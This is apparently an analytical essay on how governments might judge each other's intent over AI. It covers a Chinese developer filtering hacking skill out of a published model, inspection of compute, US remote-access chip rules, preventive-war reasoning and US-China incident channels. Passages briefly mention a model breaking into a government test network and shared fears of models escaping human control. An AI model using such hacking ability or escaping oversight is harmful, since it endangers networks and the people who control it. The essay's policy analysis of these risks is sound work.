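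Moonshot gave up some of the model's hacking skill, but the loss was limited. The model completed 81% of the tasks instead of 90.5%, which doubled its failure rate. Its predecessor had completed only 33%, so Moonshot still published a far better hacking tool than the one it replaced. People who have the missing material can probably also train the public model on it and recover some of the lost skill.

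Outsiders can check part of this account. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has published its own test results for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and could test the new model in the same way. That would confirm roughly how well the public version can hack, but not whether Moonshot had kept a version with the full 90.5%, or who else had a copy.

Moonshot had its own reasons to look responsible. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused it of training the earlier Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Customers might also avoid a developer whose model became known for break-ins. Moonshot wasn't alone, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing a model's weights because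 of the cybersecurity risk.

The minister can learn little from this about Beijing's intentions. Moonshot bore the loss from releasing a weaker model, and the Chinese government may have lost nothing. CSET warns that companies' motives can differ from those of the state where they are based. A hostile government might even have welcomed the change. Anyone can use a published model to attack Chinese networks, so such a government would want its own version to be good at hacking but not the public one.

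Suppose 30% of leading developers in benign states would make such a cut, compared with 25% in hostile states. These numbers are invented, and the real gap is probably smaller. Learning of the cut would then lower the ministry's estimate of the probability that China is hostile from 20% to 17%. An American company's decision to weaken or withhold a model should prompt the same small adjustment.

The filtering would be stronger evidence of benign intent if the state had given something up. Beijing could, for example, forbid the PLA to hold an unfiltered version and let foreign inspectors check. They would struggle to confirm compliance, because a hidden copy of the model would fit on a few disks.

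### What inspectors could verify

Data centres are harder to hide than disks, so most proposals for checking AI agreements concentrate on chips. Inspectors could try to find out how much compute a state has, whether it is training models or running finished ones, and what the work is for:

| Question | How inspectors could check | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| **How much compute?** | Satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, cameras, searches for hidden rooms | Many small sites |
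| **Training or running?** | Power use, declared workloads, limits on how fast chips exchange data | Training split between sites, or disguised as ordinary use |
| **For what purpose?** | Whether the owner's account is plausible | A plausible lie |

A state has the best prospects of proving how much compute its AI programme has. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines several methods, so that a state hiding a large site would have to evade all of them. A data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips, and the companies that sell them keep records. Small sites are harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that the chips at Huawei's Horinger site would fill more than 100 sites of 1,000 chips each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that improvements in spreading training across sites may make it unsafe to exempt data centres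 with only hundreds or a few thousand chips.

Telling training from running is harder, but the two differ physically. Training a large model makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while running a finished one usually takes far fewer chips working closely together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, suggests restricting the connections between chips so that a data centre can run models but not do large-scale training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such limits as promising and probably feasible with existing technology, though with "numerous drawbacks". It also says that a state which controls its own data centres might make training and running harder to tell apart.

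Inspectors can learn almost nothing about a programme's purpose from these methods. The method that comes closest to revealing it is the sanity check in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which assesses whether an organisation's stated activities make sense given its aims and incentives. This resembles the test of whether AI spending makes commercial sense, and it has the same weakness.

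A treaty against large training runs might do a lot to prevent the dangers it was written for, but it would leave an army free to use the models it already had. GPT-6.2 Astra was a finished model when it broke into AISI's hardest test network, and an army could also plan supply convoys or pick targets without training a new model. Fine-tuning is a form of training, but a small job could easily fall below any limit aimed at the largest models.

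To establish a programme's purpose, inspectors would have to read the work itself, including the questions that officers and companies put to the models. Even benign states would refuse this, to protect their secrets.

Accepting inspectors is some evidence of benign intent, because a hostile state is more likely to have a secret site to protect. The evidence is stronger if the inspectors can choose which sites to visit. But a state that planned to attack with existing models could accept inspections of its training without giving up anything it needed.

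### Lessons from a missile treaty

Hickey looks for remedies in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Under the treaty, which lapsed in 2019, inspectors could count missiles, read serial numbers and watch crews destroy the weapons. Because the treaty banned the whole class, finding such a missile was enough to establish a violation, whatever the missile was for.

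AI models lack most of the features that made this possible. A model's owner can change any serial number it has, and watching technicians delete one copy doesn't show whether others remain. Hickey acknowledges the problem of false digital identities.

Hickey's first proposal is red lines, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves. The United States and China would have to agree on which risks they share, and in 2024 Hickey saw no such consensus. Red lines can also become outdated. A ban on models with serious hacking skills might have been useful in 2024, but by late 2026 such models were on sale in the United States and free to download from China.

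Hickey's most original idea, a form of information sharing, is a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies". The original Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed over one another's territory to photograph military forces. Under the digital version, states would test one another's AI models. This would add little for public models, since NIST tested Kimi without a treaty. It would be most valuable for military models, which states would be least willing to share. Hickey's example is a model that can find mobile nuclear launchers, and the state that owned such a model might well keep the test results secret. Even a state willing to share its models could hand over a weaker one than its army used.

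Hickey is more hopeful about national technical means, the treaty term for satellites and other remote sensors, with AI helping to sort the data. States can use these sensors without anyone's permission, and the technology has improved since 1987. The sensors can reveal new launchers, troop movements and perhaps patterns that human analysts miss, but they can't detect a software update or most preparations for a cyberattack.

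The most practical proposal is to limit the weapons that AI controls, because inspectors can count drones and missiles whatever software they run. Two states could agree, for example, to cap the number of long-range attack drones near a shared border. The limit would be worth having even if each side still thought the other was hostile. It wouldn't cover hacking, intelligence work or updates to the drones' software.

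Hickey treats the 1987 treaty as a model of verification, but it was also a costly signal, because Gorbachev accepted terms that favoured the other side. Yoder argues that such terms make an arms agreement revealing, since a hostile state would readily sign one that left it relatively stronger. An AI agreement would be better evidence of American intentions if it capped compute at a level that the United States would reach long before China did, and better evidence of Chinese intentions if China admitted inspectors while American data centres stayed closed. Even a benign government would hesitate to make either concession, because doing so would leave it more exposed.

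## What follows if intent stays unreadable?

A ministry will often have to act while it still puts the chance that a rival is hostile near 20%. Because neither government can rule out hostile aims, the fear is that each will plan for the worst, match what the other builds, restrict what the other can buy, and then take the other's restrictions as proof of hostility. The evidence supports some of these steps much better than others.

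### Planning for the worst

A government can prepare for a hostile rival without believing the rival is hostile. Suppose preparing costs 5% of the loss it would prevent if the rival turned out to be hostile. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of hostility is above 5%, so nearly every benign state will prepare.

A rival that sees the preparations should learn little about intent from them. If all hostile states and 90% of benign ones would prepare, seeing preparations raises an estimated 20% chance that the state is hostile only to 22%. Evidence this weak should not make suspicion keep growing, so a spiral needs another cause. One possible cause is that officials forget how frightening they look from outside, as Butterfield warned. Another is that preparations can increase the damage each side could do, which raises the expected harm even if nobody becomes more suspicious.

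That second cause depends on what a government buys. Repaired hospital software and spare generators protect a country without threatening anyone, but a secret stock of flaws in a rival's networks is a direct threat to that rival. A ministry that can't read intent can still favor protective measures, although no network is perfectly defended and most governments will also want to keep some flaws in reserve.

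The evidence that the United States and China are matching each other's AI build-outs is weaker than talk of an arms race suggests. The big American companies are building mostly to win customers and keep up with one another. China's spending does respond to US policy, but much of that response is meant to protect against chip controls. Restrictions therefore helped cause China's build-out, which is the reverse of the feared sequence, in which a build-out leads to restrictions.

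### A chip rule that sorts by nationality

American controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, but for years those companies could rent the same chips abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in countries such as Malaysia could therefore serve Chinese AI developers.

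A new rule narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. That is less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site.

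The licence test depends on where the customer is based and how much it rents, and hardly at all on what it does with the chips:

| Who rents the chips | Does this control require a licence? |
|---|---|
| **A Chinese retailer** forecasting demand on 2,000 H100s | Yes |
| **A Chinese developer** training a general model on 2,000 H100s, which the PLA may later download | Yes |
| **A Chinese video app** recommending clips on 2,000 H100s | Perhaps not, because there is an exception for commercial recommender systems |
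| **A Chinese contractor** fine-tuning a targeting model on 200 H100s, at a site with no other Chinese customers | No, though other controls on military users may apply |

The control therefore fails in both directions, because it catches the retailer and can miss the contractor. *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that American officials will review applications case by case. They could ask applicants what the computing is for, but they would struggle to check the answers.

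Washington has tried harder to sort users elsewhere. In January the Federal Register (2026) set out conditions for selling some advanced chips to China itself. Sales must comply with existing controls on who uses the chips and for what, buyers must screen their remote customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. These checks may identify the first customer fairly well, but they can't stop that customer from publishing a model that the PLA then downloads. Another condition, which doesn't require sorting users, caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive.

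If officials can't separate civilian from military users, they can only admit everyone or exclude everyone above some limit, so a blunt rule may be a sensible response to ignorance. But Washington may not have wanted to separate them. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions, and promised to promote American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, had a broader aim. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race, and called China "our foremost enemy".

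Beijing can't tell from the text of this rule whether Washington fears only the PLA or wants to hold back China's whole economy, because either motive could have produced it. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion.

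So the last step of the sequence does happen, and each side describes the other's conduct as hostile. But diplomacy continued, and Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug, with the disputes over AI chips unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip curbs to test the détente. After only a few weeks, it is too early to know whether it will last.

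### Would a frightened state attack first?

The worst outcome would be a preventive attack, in which a state strikes because it expects to be much weaker later. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that if everyone can see a state arming, its rival's threat to attack should deter it and keep the peace. If the state can arm in secret, it may hope to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

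A simplified version with invented numbers shows who is harmed. If State A arms secretly, it loses 8, but it gains 10 from its new weapons if nobody attacks. State B loses 100 if A arms and B does nothing. If B attacks preventively, it loses 10 and removes the danger.

If A never armed, B would never attack, so A would be tempted to arm. But if A always armed, B would always attack, and A would be wasting its money. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. A arms 10% of the time, so B expects to lose 10 by waiting, the same as it would lose by attacking. B attacks 20% of the time, so A expects to gain 8 from arming, the same as arming costs. Nine out of ten attacks then hit a state that has not armed.

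If attacking reduced B's payoff by 50, A would arm half the time, and only half the attacks would be mistakes. Preventive war is therefore especially dangerous for innocent states when it is easy, because the threat of attack keeps most states from arming but B still can't tell which ones have armed. Debs and Monteiro reach a similar result in their full model and illustrate it with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons Washington had cited as a reason for war. The Bush administration also had other motives, so the case shows that the model's mechanism is plausible but doesn't show that it was the whole cause.

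AI fits the theory awkwardly. A state can arm in secret more easily with AI, because a rival can't easily see a model being converted to military use and can't credibly threaten to bomb every large data centre. But attacking a data centre would probably achieve less than attacking a weapons factory, because copies of the model may be stored elsewhere. If attacking A's data centres prevented only 30 of B's loss of 100, B should attack only if it were more than a third sure that A was arming. If it prevented only 5, B shouldn't attack even if it were certain.

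Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to act anyway, though usually short of war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think the threat already exists. They want governments to make the threat clearer so that no state attempts such a bid.

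The deterrent works only if rivals can recognise a bid for dominance. A huge American training run might be such a bid, or just a company's attempt to sell more subscriptions. Governments could avoid the question of intent by threatening any project that passed a set level of capability, but they would then need to know what companies' unreleased models can do, which is hard to learn from outside. Covert sabotage is also cheap, and in the invented example, cheap attacks are the most likely to hit the wrong target.

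In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, however, Burdette and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND judge a preventive war over AI to be unlikely. Their judgement seems justified for the United States and China. To start one, a leader would have to believe that the rival was about to gain a large and lasting advantage, that it would abuse the advantage, and that an attack would prevent this without unbearable losses. Few leaders are likely to believe all of that about a technology whose limits nobody knows.

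Past cases support the same conclusion. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but did not. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China now can.

The two positions are closer than they look, because sabotage can happen without war. The malware Stuxnet wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran did not go to war over it. Covert interference with AI projects therefore looks much more likely between two nuclear powers than an invasion or open bombing campaign. The danger is that the victim could misjudge an intrusion, or a saboteur who fails could try something more violent.

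### Reasons for calm

A ministry that learns nothing about its rival's intent should still put the chance that the rival is hostile at 20%, which may be far too low to justify a war. If a war would do half as much harm as being dominated, attacking makes sense only when the chance of domination is above 50%. The rival's AI may also prove less capable than feared, and the attack may fail, which are further reasons for caution.

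This works only if leaders notice how uncertain they are, which many of Europe's leaders in 1914 did not. The arithmetic will do little to reassure a minister who is sure a rival is six months from overwhelming power.

Nuclear weapons also limit what a state can gain from better AI. A country that can destroy its attacker's cities after any first strike is hard to conquer, even if the attacker has better AI for planning supply convoys or finding flaws in networks. It can therefore tolerate falling somewhat behind in AI. This protection would weaken if AI could disable the systems that order retaliation, or find missile submarines despite the countermeasures that Fearon expects. Nuclear deterrence does little to prevent hacking, economic pressure or a limited war over Taiwan.

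Ambiguity about intent can help states back down. Pauly (2022), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that because nuclear technology has civilian uses, a government under pressure can give up weapons work without admitting that it ever did any, which spares it humiliation at home and abroad. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 while still maintaining that it had never wanted a bomb. A deal that required a confession would have been much harder for Iran to sign.

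Governments could find plenty of similar excuses in AI. Beijing could close a military computing project and describe the closure as a merger of inefficient data centres. Washington could relax a chip control and call it a trade concession. Neither would have to say that the other had been right. But a government that never admitted to a programme can restart it just as quietly. Inspectors who insisted on establishing what had happened might also remove the excuse that made the retreat possible.

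### Rules on behaviour

Governments could regulate what states do with AI instead of what they have, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest. In 2022, for example, decades after talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, the United States made a narrower promise not to conduct destructive tests of missiles that hit satellites. That year, 155 countries backed a United Nations resolution against such tests. These tests leave debris that anyone with good radar can track, so nobody has to decide what a spacecraft is for. But China and Russia voted against the resolution, which shows that rivals may reject a rule even if outsiders can check compliance.

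A comparable rule for AI would have to forbid something that victims notice, such as shutting down hospitals or power stations. Victims would know they had been attacked, but not always by whom. Barack Obama and Xi made a promise of this kind in 2015, agreeing that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Known intrusions declined for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

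Rules on behaviour also leave the capability in place. An army could spend ten years obeying a ban on attacking power stations while preparing to break it on the first day of a war. It might even hide software in the grid, and the two governments would argue about whether that was an attack or spying. The ban would still be useful in peacetime, when a state that breaks it expects to face consequences.

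### Keeping people in control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have made the most progress on a rule that suits both whatever their aims. In November 2024 they agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A hostile state has nearly as much reason as a benign one to stop software from starting a nuclear war by accident, so neither government needs to trust the other's motives.

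They have since used broader language. China's summary of the September 2026 summit said that "AI must be kept under human control". After the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, not only those about nuclear weapons (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

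"Involved" could mean a general who spends an hour on one target or a lieutenant who approves a hundred in a minute. Outsiders would have trouble telling the two apart, and a person can approve aggression as easily as defence. Even the narrower nuclear promise has a gap, because a president who controls the decision may still be badly misled by software that wrongly reports incoming missiles.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

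The two governments also agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Lonergan calls these confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely, and notes that they have no enforcement or verification. China's commerce ministry counts a conversation during that month's trade negotiations as the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House said the next would take place by November.

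It is not clear that the new round of US-China AI talks took place. In Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), published on 11 November, Bessent says that work on the round has begun and that the two countries are setting up the channel. Gilad Abiri's commentary for Caixin on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still describes the session as due that month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session had taken place or reported any result. The understanding on human involvement that Bessent described came from the leaders' own meeting.

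The agenda was sensible. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, lists what the negotiators still had to settle: a shared definition of a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen to a government that failed to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, had raised the question of which incidents to report in September, when nobody outside the talks knew what would count as one.

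Most of the Chinese list concerns models that escape human control. Both governments fear that, so they can cooperate on it without first determining each other's intentions. Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a model, which would also avoid the question of intent. Requirements for release would not cover models that armies or companies keep for themselves.

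A warning channel can help with some misunderstandings. In June 1967, during a war in the Middle East, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship. The Soviets could check the message by watching where the aircraft went, which made it more credible. A message about an AI incident would be convincing for the same reason if it included details that helped the victim stop the intrusion. A government that had ordered the attack would be less willing to send those details.

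The channel could also make a government's silence look like evidence of an attack. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate American attack, and that Washington would call after 90% of accidents and, to deceive Beijing, after 30% of attacks. A call should lower Beijing's estimate of a deliberate attack from 50% to 25%, but silence should raise it to 88%. Yet Washington might be silent only because an American company had not yet noticed or reported what its software was doing. Each government would need prompt reports from its own developers before it could use the channel well.

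Direct communication between states also depends on someone answering. When an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to China's defence minister, and Beijing declined the call.
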